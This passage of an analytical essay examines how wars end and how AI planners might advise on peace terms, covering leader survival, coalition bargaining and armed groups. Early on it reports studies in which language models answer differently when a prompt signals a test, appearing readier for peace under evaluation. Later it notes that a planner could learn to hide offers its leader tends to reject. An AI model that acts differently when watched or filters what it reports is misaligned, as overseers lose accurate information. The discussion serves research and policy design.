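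That sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and the average fell for every model. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 when it was included. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. They also gave less weight to military deaths and economic cost, and there was no clear sign that they gave more to civilian deaths overall. *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025), an earlier experiment with older models, had likewise found that the chance of victory and domestic support mattered about twice as much as the various costs.

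Chupilkin asked about starting wars, and the effect on decisions to stop them could be different. If it is similar, a planner will look readier for peace during an evaluation than it is in use, and its answers may depend less on the facts. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's average fell to 0.06, meaning it gave almost the same answer in every case. Evaluators who offered only good settlements would not notice if a planner recommended peace whatever the terms.

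Calling the exercise a game can also change how models respond. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked them directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in a board game. The models in Payne's tournament may have escalated more freely because they treated the war as fiction, or they may have held back because the setting resembled a safety test. His results show how three models played under his rules, but they are weak evidence of how those models would advise a president.

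### An experiment that would separate the causes

League and Dawson propose starting with one fixed version of one model in one scenario, then varying whether the player receives a goal or sets its own, and whether it picks moves from a list or writes them. They think a few hundred runs would be enough. This experiment would answer the question their own games raised, but it leaves out deadlines, and it is designed more to explain escalation than to test whether a model accepts the right offers.

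A fuller experiment could extend the simple test of whether a planner with a reservation point of 50 accepts 55 and refuses 45. The model would lead A in a war already under way. B would follow a script, offering 55 in half of the runs and 45 in the other half. The war would end if A accepted, and there would be no accidents. The war should also be fictional, because models sometimes repeat history instead of responding to the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of the situation. A model playing the Korean War might similarly sign an armistice in July 1953 just because the real one was signed then.

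| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Objective | A sets its own goal; A must settle the dispute on its terms; A must get the best result it can after losses |
| Moves | A list that includes accepting the offer; free text |
| Deadline | None; fighting stops on turn 12 and each side keeps what it holds |
| Model | Fixed versions of four models from different developers |

This gives 48 combinations. If researchers ran each one 100 times, for 4,800 games in total, they could measure how a deadline changes each model's response to either offer, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

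If the models turn down 55 mainly when they have to settle on A's terms, League and Dawson are right about goals. If they turn it down under every objective, with or without a list, Panda and Reddie's explanation becomes more likely, and large gaps between models would suggest that the cause is how each developer trained its model. If a deadline lowers acceptance only when A must settle on its terms, GPT-5.2's late gambles were probably due more to the all-or-nothing prize than to time pressure.

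Researchers should repeat some of the runs with Chupilkin's sentence at the top of the prompt to measure how much the answers depend on the model detecting that it is being tested. Human teams should also play some of the same games, because a model that refuses 55 may concede at least as readily as the officials it would advise.

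## Leader survival and the national interest

The officials a planner advises may refuse offers that would benefit their country. Suppose country A gains from any settlement above 40, but its leader will lose office after signing anything below 55. The leader will refuse every offer between 40 and 55. If B offers 50, A forgoes a gain of 10. If 50 is the most B will concede, the war continues even though the two countries have a bargaining range of 40 to 50. Neither better intelligence about B nor an outside guarantee would help.

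A leader can also settle for less than the country should accept. One who needs peace before an election might sign at 35, which would leave the country 5 worse off.

### What happens to leaders who lose

In *Fighting for Survival* (Goemans, 2000), the political scientist Hein Goemans argues that leaders consider their own fate when they decide whether to end a losing war. They may stay in power, lose it, or lose it and suffer exile, prison or death. The likelihood of each fate depends on the type of regime and how badly the war ends. Goemans separates democracies and dictatorships from mixed regimes, which *War and Punishment* (Goemans, 2000) describes as governments of several competing groups that shut much of the population out of power. Only leaders of mixed regimes are likely to face exile, prison or death after a modest defeat as well as a disastrous one.

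Suppose a leader values keeping office at 100, losing it safely at 60, and losing it with further punishment at 0. Another offensive has a 20 percent chance of victory and otherwise ends in disaster.

| Leader | What defeat brings | Value of settling for a modest loss | Value of the offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | Voters forgive a modest loss half the time and a disaster never | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80 | 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68 |
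| Dictator | Repression works after a modest loss; a disaster brings punishment | 100 | 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20 |
| Leader of a mixed regime | Punishment after either | 0 | 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20 |

The democrat and the dictator settle, and the leader of the mixed regime attacks. That leader still prefers to attack even if the chance of victory falls to 1 percent, because the offensive is then worth 1 and the settlement is still worth nothing. Such a leader may learn from each battle exactly how strong the enemy is and still not lower any demands. The democrat's restraint depends on lenient voters, as it does in Downs and Rocke's model.

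Goemans finds that wars with a losing mixed regime last longer than others and kill more soldiers on both sides. *War and Punishment* adds case studies of Germany, Britain, France and Russia in the First World War. Germany, which Goemans treats as a mixed regime, seems to fit well. Its war aims grew as its prospects worsened after the Battle of the Marne in 1914, according to 1914-1918-online's *War Aims and War Aims Discussions (Germany)*. But that article links the growth to power shifting towards the army's Supreme Command, which could have raised Germany's aims even if nobody feared punishment.

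The fates of Germany's leaders also varied more than the theory suggests. Hindenburg became president in 1925, while Kaiser Wilhelm II went into exile in the Netherlands and Ludendorff fled to Sweden for a few months. Ludendorff therefore ran a real personal risk in 1918, but this does not show that it drove his offensives.

Goemans later collected data on how leaders leave office. About 8 percent of those who left by regular means, such as an election, suffered exile, jail or death, compared with 80 percent of those who left by irregular means, such as a coup. Giacomo Chiozza and Goemans used this distinction in *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), which covers more than eighty years of conflicts. They argue that leaders who expect a regular removal have much to lose from a war, while those who expect a coup or revolution have little to lose and may gain from one. In a 2004 article,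 they had found that the outcome of a war had less effect on democrats' time in office than on autocrats'. Both works support the idea that leaders' fates shape their choices about war, but the book mainly explains why leaders start conflicts, so it is only indirect evidence about why they refuse to end them.

### Who gets the blame

Regime type may be too crude a guide, because two leaders of the same country can face different risks. In *The Decider's Dilemma*, Croco (2011) defines a culpable leader as one who was in office when the war began, or who took over during the war and was politically connected to a culpable predecessor. By this definition, Lyndon Johnson was culpable for the American war in Vietnam, but Richard Nixon, who came from the other party, was not. Croco finds that culpable leaders are more likely than others to achieve favourable outcomes. She reports in a later book,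 *Peace at What Price?*, that they are also much more likely to be punished at home if they fail to win.

Culpable leaders may get better results without trying harder. A leader who chose a war may have chosen one that looked winnable, while a successor often inherits a war that is already going badly. Croco controls for the balance of forces, but cannot control for everything the first leader knew.

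Blame also matters only if somebody can remove the leader. Earlier research disagreed about whether democrats or autocrats are punished more for defeat. Croco and Jessica Weeks argue in *War outcomes and leader tenure* (2016) that this was because researchers had overlooked both leaders' culpability and how easily a country's institutions let others remove them. Some dictators answer to a party or a group of officers who can dismiss them, and others answer to nobody. An analyst estimating an enemy leader's reservation point should ask who could remove that leader and whether they hold the leader responsible for the war.

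Mattes and Morgan (2004), in *When Do They Stop?*, model the people who could remove a leader. The leaders in their model want above all to stay in office, so they respond to a winning coalition, the supporters whose backing they need. The settlement a leader can sign depends on what these supporters expected from the war, the losses it is causing, and how much they mind those losses.

A simplified calculation, which is not Mattes and Morgan's own, shows how this can produce the gap between 40 and 55. Suppose the supporters expected 70, the war has cost 20, and each unit of cost lowers the terms they will accept by 0.75. The leader's minimum is then:

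70 − 0.75 × 20 = 55

If the leader depended instead on the families of conscripts, whose demands fell by 1.5 for each unit, the minimum would be 40. A leader can also raise the minimum by accident. If a speech promising total victory lifted the supporters' expectations to 85, the minimum would be 70.

### When the government changes

If the people in charge are the obstacle to peace, replacing them may end the war. Elizabeth Stanley develops this argument in *Paths to Peace* (2009). She uses the governing coalition, the group that decides whether to keep fighting, to explain why wars continue long after both sides should have learned from the fighting what to expect. Some leaders benefit from the war, some fail to learn from it because of poor information or their own biases, and some want to stop but cannot because allies or domestic rivals prevent them. These obstacles become built into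 institutions as the war goes on, which makes a long war harder to end.

A change in the coalition can remove them, even if it doesn't bring doves to power on both sides. As Slantchev explains in a review of the book, Stanley expects peace to become more likely if one side becomes moderately more hawkish while the other becomes more dovish, because the second side's wish to settle may outweigh the first side's larger demands.

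Stanley's main case is the Korean War, in which the last fifteen months of deadlock ended after Dwight Eisenhower replaced Truman and Stalin died. She argues that Stalin had trapped China in the war and that Truman could neither back down over prisoners nor escalate. Slantchev asks how Stalin could have done this, since if he had threatened to withdraw military aid, China could have made peace and no longer needed it. Slantchev suggests, without claiming that it is true, that Mao kept fighting for domestic reasons until Eisenhower's threat to extend the war to China changed his calculation. *Ending the Korean War*, an article in the RUSI Journal, rejects the American nuclear threat as the cause and credits an international effort at the UN to negotiate a solution.

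Slantchev also questions the direction of cause and effect. Stalin's death had nothing to do with the war, but many changes of government do. Britain's Parliament turned to Churchill in May 1940 because the previous policy had failed. If a country replaces its leader to make peace, the real cause of the peace is whatever persuaded people that the war was failing, and the new leader only carries it out. Slantchev adds that Stanley leaves out commitment problems, which could also explain long wars.

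### Fear or sincere belief

A leader who fights on to avoid prison is hard to distinguish from one who expects to win, because both may give the same orders. Suppose A's leader can accept a settlement worth 50 to the country or order an offensive worth 100 if it succeeds and 10 if it fails. The offensive is better for the country if its chance of success is above 44 percent. A leader who sincerely puts the chance at 50 percent will order it, but so may one who puts it at 20 percent and expects to be prosecuted after a settlement. Fear of prison may also lead a leader to believe the offensive will succeed, because someone with no safe way to stop fighting has a strong motive to believe hopeful forecasts.

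Private forecasts, which historians sometimes find, would help to distinguish a leader's concern for their own survival from concern for the national interest. It would also help to compare the leader with a second decision-maker who had the same information but faced a different personal risk. An AI planner could create a better record than most governments keep by storing the forecast a leader saw before each decision. A leader who attacked after seeing a 20 percent estimate of success would have to explain why, though the true reason may be that they didn't trust the software.

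Reverse causation is another problem. If leaders who gamble tend to lose disastrously, and disastrous losses lead to prison, the data will link fighting on with punishment even if no leader acted out of fear. Sudduth (2020), in *Leader culpability and coups during civil war*, points out that many theories assume leaders anticipate losing office, yet very little research examines how leaders are removed during a war. Nearly a quarter of the coups attempted since 1950 occurred during civil wars. A leader may therefore worry more about surviving this month's offensive than about the eventual peace, and could refuse a settlement because officers would overthrow anyone who signed it.

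### Whose interest a planner would learn

Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of their answers, and a government might similarly train a planner on its leader's decisions to approve or reject draft settlements. If A's leader approved every draft above 55 and rejected every one below, the planner would learn a minimum of 55. Those decisions would not show whether the leader rejected 50 because the country could do better or because signing would end the leader's career.

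Staff could look for changes in the minimum that nothing in the war explains. If the leader starts approving offers of 45 just after winning re-election, and the front and the forecasts haven't changed, the earlier minimum probably reflected the leader's concern for their own survival.

The planner might also learn to omit certain offers. If the leader always rejects offers of 50, the planner gains nothing by presenting them and could stop doing so. Ministers reading its reports would then conclude that B had never offered anything worth discussing. The government should therefore log every offer before the planner filters or ranks it.

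A planner given a fixed "national interest" doesn't have to learn one from the leader, but somebody has to choose the number. A figure of 40 for A could be the average of a capital that would accept 25 and an equally populous border region that would accept no less than 55, and officials in the capital might think 40 generous.

The leader's survival can also be part of the national interest. Suppose a settlement at 45 carries a 20 percent chance of a coup that would cost the country 50. It is then worth:

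45 − 0.2 × 50 = 35

This is less than the 40 that A can expect from fighting on, so the leader could refuse it in good faith. But a threatened leader has an obvious reason to exaggerate the danger of a coup, so an office independent of the leader should estimate it.

### Votes, disclosure and safe exits

Requiring the legislature to approve termination conditions would give the decision to people with different careers at stake, but they might not want to make it. Hulme (2026), in *War and Responsibility*, finds that members of the US Congress support interventions in their speeches while avoiding votes that would make them responsible. Croco's work suggests that legislators who voted for a war, and for the conditions under which it should end, could themselves take the blame for a modest defeat, which would give them the same reason as the leader to refuse one.

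Disclosure would let voters judge the decision itself, which the voters in Downs and Rocke's model cannot do. If voters knew that fighting on was worth only 40, a leader who accepted a settlement worth 50 could show that it was the better choice, and a leader who refused it would have to explain why. But B would also learn the figure and would offer only 41. A government could instead show the estimates to a small committee in closed session and publish them after the war. Later publication would do little to restrain a leader who expects to be dead or in exile by then. It would also tempt the leader's staff to give the planner optimistic inputs during the war, so the published record should include the planner's inputs and who supplied them.

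A safe exit changes the leader's incentives without revealing A's minimum. In the earlier example, asylum would raise the value of settling from 0 to 60 for the leader of the mixed regime. That is more than the 20 the offensive is worth if asylum is no longer available after a disaster. If asylum remains available even then, the offensive is worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68, and the leader will attack before leaving. The offer must therefore expire if the leader launches another offensive.

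Leaders do not always take such offers. Krcmaric contrasts Idi Amin of Uganda, who fled in 1979 and lived comfortably in Saudi Arabia, with Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, who fought until he was killed in 2011 although several states had offered him sanctuary. Some commentators blamed Gaddafi's refusal on the threat of international prosecution. By then he could have learned from what happened to Charles Taylor, the Liberian president who accepted asylum in Nigeria in 2003. Nigeria gave Taylor up in 2006, and an international court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

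Exile can also cause trouble for the country the leader leaves. *I'll Be Back?* (Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch, 2023) examines whether former leaders destabilise their countries from abroad. Victims may reasonably object to a comfortable retirement for the person responsible for the war, and leaders who can count on exile risk less by starting the next one. A planner could list asylum among the possible terms of a settlement, but elected officials should decide whether to offer it.

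### Binding an elected government

A believer in democracy might object to the idea of a gap. If voters who knew everything the planner knew would still remove a leader for signing at 50, it is hard to see what authority anyone would have to call 40 the country's true reservation point. The voters may value the land, or the refusal to yield it, more than the planner's designers did. A rule that forced the government to accept any offer above 40 would let an earlier legislature, or a committee of analysts, overrule the voters.

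This objection is persuasive when the leader faces punishment from informed voters. It is much weaker when the pressure comes from a few generals, or from voters who have seen only the leader's promises of victory. It also applies mainly to rules that dictate the decision. A rule could instead require the government to show a legislative committee every offer that the planner rates above fighting on, and to explain any refusal. The government would remain free to refuse, and a new majority could change the termination conditions by an open vote.

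Goemans's argument suggests that such a rule is most needed in mixed regimes, but they would also be the least likely to adopt it, because a leader who expects prison after a modest defeat has little reason to let anyone else see the offer.

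## Coalition partners with different conditions for peace

A leader may want to accept a peace offer that an ally refuses. Suppose A and C are fighting B together over something worth 100. A would accept a coalition share of 50, C requires 65, and B will concede at most 60. If both partners have to agree, the war continues even though A would accept 60.

A can compensate C for agreeing to peace. If each partner values every point of the coalition's share equally, a settlement at 60 leaves A 10 points better off than fighting on and C 5 points worse off, so any compensation worth between 5 and 10 points makes peace better for both. A could offer money, weapons, a defence treaty or a larger part of the land.

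A can also make a separate peace. B would still have to fight C, so it might offer A terms worth only 52, but that still exceeds A's minimum of 50. C might then expect 30 from fighting alone. C's minimum of 65 therefore depends on A's help, and a credible threat by A to leave could persuade C to accept the 60 without any payment.

### Combining the partners' minimums

If the partners share one AI planner, they have to decide how it should combine their minimums. The table compares four rules.

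| Rule | Lowest share the planner accepts | Effect on the length of the war | Incentive to misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 65 | Longest, because the toughest partner decides | Overstate, to force a better offer |
| A decides as lead state | 50 | Shortest here, but C as leader would hold out for 65 | Little, because C's report does not count, but C may obstruct the deal |
| Equal weights | 57.5 | In between | C overstates and A understates |
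| Side payments | 57.5 | In between, plus time spent haggling | C overstates its shortfall and A understates its gain |

Unanimity has an advantage if B can concede more than it admits. If B's true limit were 75, a coalition that could not accept less than 65 might get more than A would alone. *Alliances and negotiations* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2005) models an alliance that bargains as a group and finds that unanimity leads to more aggressive tactics than majority rule. An earlier version of the paper also finds that minimum safeguards for each member can produce a worse agreement than no safeguards. A planner that gave every ally its own red lines could have the same problem.

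Unanimity also rewards partners for overstating the minimum they will accept. Piazolo and Vanberg (2024), in *Legislative bargaining with private information*, study a proposer who has two chances to win the votes of two people. Each voter has a secret minimum offer they will accept, and talks may collapse after a first refusal. Under unanimity, a voter who refuses appears to have a high minimum and gets a better second offer. Under majority rule, appearing to have a high minimum is a disadvantage, because the proposer can seek the other vote instead. Agreement in the first round is therefore more likely under majority rule.

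This result is mathematical, and its use in war is limited because an outvoted ally still has an army and could keep fighting. But it suggests a rule for larger coalitions, which is to use the middle of the partners' minimums. If a third partner required 55, the middle minimum would be 55, and C could report 65 or 95 without changing it.

An average is much easier to manipulate. With equal weights, C can block the offer of 60 by falsely reporting a minimum of 71, which raises the average to 60.5. A can undo this by falsely reporting 45, which lowers the average to 58.

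Side payments lead to the same threshold as equal weights, since A's gain covers C's shortfall only when B offers at least 57.5, but with side payments C agrees willingly. However, C might claim to need 68 in order to collect 8 instead of 5. If it claimed 72, A would have to pay 12 for a gain of 10, and the war would go on even though a payment of 7 would have satisfied both. A is buying C's consent, and no procedure removes this risk entirely. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each hide what a good is worth to them, no voluntary arrangement can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

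### Whether coalitions prolong conflicts

The best statistical evidence concerns international crises, many of which never become wars. Chiba and Johnson (2019), in *Military Coalitions and Crisis Duration*, examined 255 crises between 1946 and 2001, 54 of which involved a coalition. They estimate that a coalition adds about 284 days to a crisis. Partners have to bargain with each other as well as with the enemy, and the enemy has to work out what several governments want and how they will combine their demands.

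States may also seek allies mainly in disputes that are already hard to settle. Chiba and Johnson try to correct for this by estimating coalition formation and crisis length together, and by counting only the time after a coalition has formed. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is less certain. Crises in the sample lasted 146 days on average, with a median of 70 days.

Chiba and Johnson draw on the political scientist Scott Wolford's work on the concessions states make to gain allies. A state that builds a coalition may have to change its war aims or strategy, share the spoils or make side payments. Wolford says in *Weak Threats Outweigh Strong Allies* that partners may also demand limits on the scale of the fighting.

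Rivalry between partners can also shorten a war. In The Monkey Cage's *The First World War ended with a whimper, not a bang* (2018), Wolford asks why Britain and France granted Germany an armistice in 1918, when its army was retreating and General John Pershing, the American commander, was planning a march on Berlin. Germany's agreement to democratise made the armistice more acceptable, but it was an imperfect guarantee because a later government could reverse it. Wolford argues that Britain and France accepted this guarantee partly because they feared that another year of war would make them more dependent on American troops and money and give President Woodrow Wilson more say over the peace.

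Suppose another year of war would have raised the coalition's total from 70 to 85 but cut the combined British and French share from 60 to 45 percent. Britain and France would have received 42 by stopping and about 38 by fighting on. A planner that tracked only the coalition's total would have recommended another year.

*1918 revisited* (Stevenson, 2005), which uses German, French and British records, also cites tensions between Washington, London and Paris to explain why the Allies granted the armistice. That makes the argument stronger than a theory fitted to one case, though exhaustion gave Britain and France another reason to stop fighting.

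Less of the research deals with how partners agree to stop. In *Wartime Alliances versus Coalition Warfare*, Weitsman complains that governments largely ignore the politics inside a coalition before they decide how to fight. Her later book uses case studies of the 1991 Gulf War, Kosovo, Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya. According to Stanford University Press, it identifies which institutional arrangements help states prevail and which weaken cohesion and raise costs. All five coalitions included the United States, so the cases may be a poor guide to coalitions of equally strong partners.

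### Syngman Rhee's prisoners

South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, wanted to fight on until Korea was united, and he feared an armistice would leave his country exposed. On June 18, 1953, he released about 25,000 North Korean prisoners who did not want to go home. Staff officers at Panmunjom had just agreed on every paragraph of the armistice, according to an *Editorial Note* in the US State Department's published records. The Communist side immediately suspended work on the remaining details.

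Rhee could do more damage by refusing to withdraw his troops. The armistice required the armies to pull back two kilometres from the front line. In a letter to General Mark Clark, the UN commander, Rhee pointed out that if the other forces withdrew and the South Koreans stayed, the enemy might break through the gaps.

Washington sent an assistant secretary of state, Walter Robertson, to Seoul. According to a June 27 telegram published by the Office of the Historian, he offered economic aid, support for a South Korean army of about 20 divisions, a high-level conference with Rhee after the armistice, and immediate negotiations on a mutual defence treaty.

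This was a side payment, but not all of it resulted from the release of the prisoners. According to the Office of the Historian, Washington had chosen a security pact earlier that spring over Plan EVERREADY, a contingency plan for taking control from Rhee. Twelve days before the release, Eisenhower (1953) offered in *Letter to President Syngman Rhee of Korea* to negotiate a treaty once there was an armistice. The clearest improvement after the release was that treaty talks could start at once, but even from this, other allies could learn that obstruction wins concessions.

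Washington meanwhile prepared to settle without Rhee, authorising Clark in late June to end the war with or without South Korean assurances and confirming this on July 8. It also warned him not to suggest to the Communists that the UN Command would use force to make South Korea comply, according to the US Army history reproduced by Korean War Online. The Communists therefore had to decide how far to rely on an agreement with the Americans that the South Korean army might ignore.

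Rhee agreed in July not to obstruct the armistice, though South Korea never signed it. The other parties signed 39 days after the release, and the last Communist offensive came during that time. The episode shows why a planner that applies a lead-state rule cannot ignore the other partners' minimums. It has to estimate how an overruled ally could wreck the settlement and what it would take to prevent that.

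### American and Israeli aims in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran together, but their aims soon diverged. Trump wanted a quick win, while Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu wanted to defeat Iran and its allies even if that took much longer, according to NDTV's *A War Trump, Netanyahu Started Together Is Now Driving Them Apart*. Both men's parties faced elections in 2026. American voters were angry about fuel prices, and Israelis were angry that Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, was still firing rockets.

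Israel was not a direct party to the talks that produced the April ceasefire, and the two sides immediately disagreed about what it covered. Lindsay (2026), in *Trump Secured a Ceasefire With Iran. Will It Last?*, reports that Pakistan's prime minister, who had helped broker the ceasefire, said it included Lebanon. Israel denied this, and the White House backed Israel. Israeli aircraft kept attacking Hezbollah, and these attacks apparently prompted Iran to close the Strait of Hormuz again.

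By June Trump seemed to have accepted Iran's demand to include Lebanon. He told Netanyahu in an angry phone call not to strike Beirut while Washington was seeking a deal. The Straits Times' *Netanyahu and Trump on collision course* reports that Netanyahu called off the attacks that day but struck the city a week later. Iran then fired ballistic missiles at Israel for the first time since the April ceasefire. Trump told the Financial Times "I call all the shots", and hours later Israel bombed Iran.

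Israel struck Beirut again on June 14, hours before Washington and Tehran announced their interim agreement. Israel's opposition did not stop the United States from settling, but it made part of the settlement hard to deliver. According to Landers and Barnhart in *U.S. officials reveal key terms of agreement to end Iran war*, the text committed Washington and Tehran "and their allies" to end operations on all fronts and to ensure Lebanon's territorial integrity. Netanyahu said Israeli forces would stay in southern Lebanon and keep their freedom of action.

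A senior Israeli official called the agreement "terrible for Israel". Officials also expected the 60-day negotiating period to be extended, which would keep Israel from attacking Iran while Israel's concerns remained unresolved. This gave them a reason to resist even a temporary halt.

The fighting that ended the agreement began with attacks on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, so blaming Israel for the collapse would require more evidence. Israel's campaign in Lebanon had a clearer effect earlier, when it gave Iran something more to demand and made an American promise of peace less valuable to Iran. If B would concede 60 for peace with both A and C but only 52 for peace with A alone, a planner that ignored C's likely behaviour would overestimate the available offer by 8.

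### Pledges not to make a separate peace

Partners who fear that the enemy will divide them often promise not to make a separate peace. Britain, France and Russia made this promise in September 1914, as did the signatories of the Declaration by United Nations in January 1942.

Such a pledge can improve the coalition's terms. Suppose B sees a 30 percent chance that A and C will split, which would let B keep 80 of the 100. If they stay together, B will eventually settle for 40. Before its costs, B can expect this from waiting:

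0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 40 = 52

B would then concede no more than 48. A pledge that B believed would raise its offer to 60.

But a pledge also gives each partner a veto, so C can still refuse the offer of 60. If B's offer rises by 1 a month, the coalition will fight for another five months to reach 65. If A loses 3 a month during that time, it will lose 15 to gain 5, so it would do better to pay 5 to C today.

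Historical cases do not clearly show how much pledges not to make a separate peace lengthen wars, because governments tend to make them in wars they already expect to be hard. Governments also do not always keep these pledges. France promised Britain in March 1940 not to seek a separate armistice, but signed one with Germany in June after the French army collapsed. Russia's Bolshevik government left the First World War in March 1918 despite its predecessor's promise.

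A weaker pledge might keep most of the benefit. Each partner could promise to show the others any offer and wait 30 days before accepting it alone, which would give the coalition time to arrange a side payment. The pledge could also lapse once the enemy offered an agreed figure, such as 57.5. The partners would have to keep that figure secret, or the enemy would have no reason to offer more.

### Separate planners with hidden minimums

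American and Israeli forces both used AI tools in the Iran war, even as friction between their governments grew, according to The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era* (2026). One can only infer what would happen if each partner also had its own planner for peace terms.

The danger is probably greatest when one partner's planner misjudges the other partner's minimum. If C's planner infers from A's public demands that A also needs 65, it will advise C to refuse 60. A may then make a separate peace and leave C with the 30 it can expect from fighting alone. C would have signed if its planner had accounted for A's readiness to leave.

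Suspicion can have the opposite effect. If C's planner sees a 40 percent chance that A will leave, C's expected value from fighting on falls from 65 to 51:

0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 30 = 51

C would now accept the 60, so distrust would end the war sooner. But B would also benefit from spreading false reports that A was about to leave, because it could then offer less.

The partners could use cryptography to compare their minimum terms without revealing them. They would learn only whether an offer satisfied both. Either partner could still enter false terms or use trial offers to work out the other's.

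A shared planner might give partners better information about each other, as a joint military command can. *How Friends Fight*, a dissertation on coalition wars from 1900 to 2003, finds that the design of command institutions improves strategic performance when partners have roughly equal bargaining power but hampers it in some other coalitions. The study measures how well coalitions fight, so it offers only indirect evidence about how they make peace. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a planner designed for equal partners would suit a coalition like that of the United States and Israel, which Trump called a "big partner" and a "very small partner".

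## Wars against non-state armed groups

An armed group may have no leader whom all its fighters would obey, whereas even a coalition partner that refuses peace has a government that could order its army to stop. The group can also split, so that one part signs a settlement while another fights on under a new name. Its members can go home, hide their weapons and return later, which makes them much harder to count than tanks. A settlement usually requires the group to disarm, which exposes it to attack.

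### Why disarming blocks a deal

After a war between states, both sides normally keep an army. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter 1997) argues that civil wars differ mainly because the two sides have to merge their forces before any neutral police or courts exist to protect them, which creates a severe commitment problem.

Suppose a settlement is worth 50 to an armed group and fighting on is worth 30. If the group could keep its army and resume the war after a betrayal, it could still expect about 30, so it would lose little by signing. A disarmed group could lose everything. If it values its destruction at 0, it should sign only if the chance of betrayal is below 40 percent. If its members value their own deaths at −400, even a 5 percent risk is too high:

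0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 400 = 27.5

Control of the army can matter more than any other term of a settlement. Robert Mugabe, whose guerrillas were fighting Rhodesia's white-minority government, said in 1977 that he would rather let Prime Minister Ian Smith have every seat in parliament than let him keep the army. A planner that gave parliamentary seats more weight than control of the army would have offered Mugabe the wrong terms.

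Walter studied 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. Only 20 percent ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55 percent of wars between states. The two sides held formal talks in 17 of the civil wars.

| | Settlement held | One side won |
|---|---|---|
| An outside power guaranteed the two sides' safety | 6 | 0 |
| No guarantee | 2 | 9 |

The two exceptions were Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, where the opposing parties had no organised armies of their own to disband. The guarantees ranged from a personal promise, which the Ethiopian emperor gave Sudanese rebels, to the deployment of more than 10,000 troops. Walter argues that a guarantor needs its own interest in the peace, enough force to punish either side, and a visible sign of resolve, such as soldiers at the camps where fighters hand in their weapons.

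The perfect record partly reflects how Walter counted. A settlement counted as a success if it lasted five years, so Sudan's qualified even though war resumed there in 1983. A very large foreign force counted as a guarantee only if it brought peace, which builds some of the result into the definition. Outside powers may also prefer to guarantee deals that look likely to hold. Even without these problems, six successes out of six are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 40 percent. A planner should treat a missing guarantee as a serious warning but should not assume that a guarantee makes a settlement safe.

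### Several groups that can block peace

The political scientist David Cunningham studies "veto players", actors that can each block a settlement. *Testing the effect of veto players on duration*, a chapter of his book, counts an actor as a veto player if it has its own preferences about the outcome, is cohesive and can continue the war alone. *Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (Cunningham, 2006) used monthly data on the parties to every civil war begun since the Second World War and found that wars with more veto players last longer. A war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as a war with two, according to *The effects of veto players on conflict severity, genocide, and the duration of peace* (2011).

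Each additional group narrows the range of settlements that everyone will accept. If each party has an 80 percent chance of accepting a draft and they decide independently, the chance that all of them accept is 64 percent with two parties but only 41 percent with four. Battles also reveal less about each side's strength when several armies are fighting, and each group has a reason to sign last, when its signature will be worth the most.

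Cunningham compares Rwanda, where two combatants negotiated early and signed an agreement, with Burundi, where talks dragged on for a decade before all the significant rebel groups had left the war. Rwanda also shows the limits of a quick settlement, because its 1993 agreement collapsed in the 1994 genocide. A weakness of the statistics is that long wars give groups more time to split, so some of the extra veto players may result from a war's length. Monthly data show who was fighting at each point, but not why a group split.

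*It Takes Two* (Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan, 2009) argues that weak rebels who can operate in remote areas may avoid defeat for years without becoming strong enough to win concessions. A planner that assumed the weaker side would settle first would repeatedly predict peace too early in these wars. Planners should also estimate a separate reservation point for each faction, and warn officials when a proposed strike would kill the only leader who could get several factions to sign an agreement.

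### How armed groups have ended

The best-known figures come from *How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008), a RAND Corporation study of 648 groups that were active at some point between 1968 and 2006. By the end of that period, 268 had ended, 136 had splintered and 244 were still active, according to RAND's summary. RAND left the splintered groups out of its percentages because their members went on using terrorism elsewhere. The last column includes them.

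| Main reason | Share of the 268 groups that ended | Share if splintering counts as an ending |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 43% | 28% |
| Policing | 40% | 26% |
| Victory for the group | 10% | 7% |
| Military force | 7% | 5% |
| Splintering | Not counted | 34% |

If a planner checked only whether a named group still existed, about a third of its reports that the group's violence had ended would be wrong.

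RAND found that nearly two-thirds of these groups had fewer than 100 members, which helps explain why the police did so much better than soldiers against them. The figures for groups strong enough to wage an insurgency are more useful for planning wars. Nearly half of those groups ended with a negotiated settlement, about a quarter won, and military force defeated roughly a fifth to a quarter.

The "politics" category also includes small groups that gave up violence without any agreement, such as a French group that carried out several attacks over the Gulf War in 1990 and 1991. The historian Audrey Kurth Cronin, writing in the CTC Sentinel, reports that only about 18 percent of groups negotiated. Those that negotiated had survived for 20 to 25 years on average, compared with about eight years for all groups. Talks failed outright for only about one in ten of them, but most talks moved slowly,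 with less violence and no resolution.

Cronin describes six ways in which groups end or decline:

- the capture or killing of the leader
- negotiation
- success, which only about 5 percent of nearly 500 groups achieved
- failure, through infighting or a loss of popular support
- repression by the police or the army
- a turn to ordinary crime, insurgency or conventional war

One group can follow several of these paths, so Cronin warns against charts that give each group a single cause. She was criticizing a different study, but RAND also assigned each group one main reason.

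Events since 2006 only partly fit the pattern. Sri Lanka's army destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009, and Colombia's FARC signed a settlement in 2016, both familiar endings for large insurgencies. RAND had found no religious group that won, but since then the Taliban have retaken Afghanistan and a former al-Qaeda affiliate has led the overthrow of Syria's government. These are prominent cases, not a new sample. Peace agreements also fell to four percent of conflict endings in the 2010s, which is another reason not to use RAND's 43 percent as a forecast.

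### Four candidate conditions

| Condition | How a planner could meet it while the threat remains | Why a planner might never meet it |
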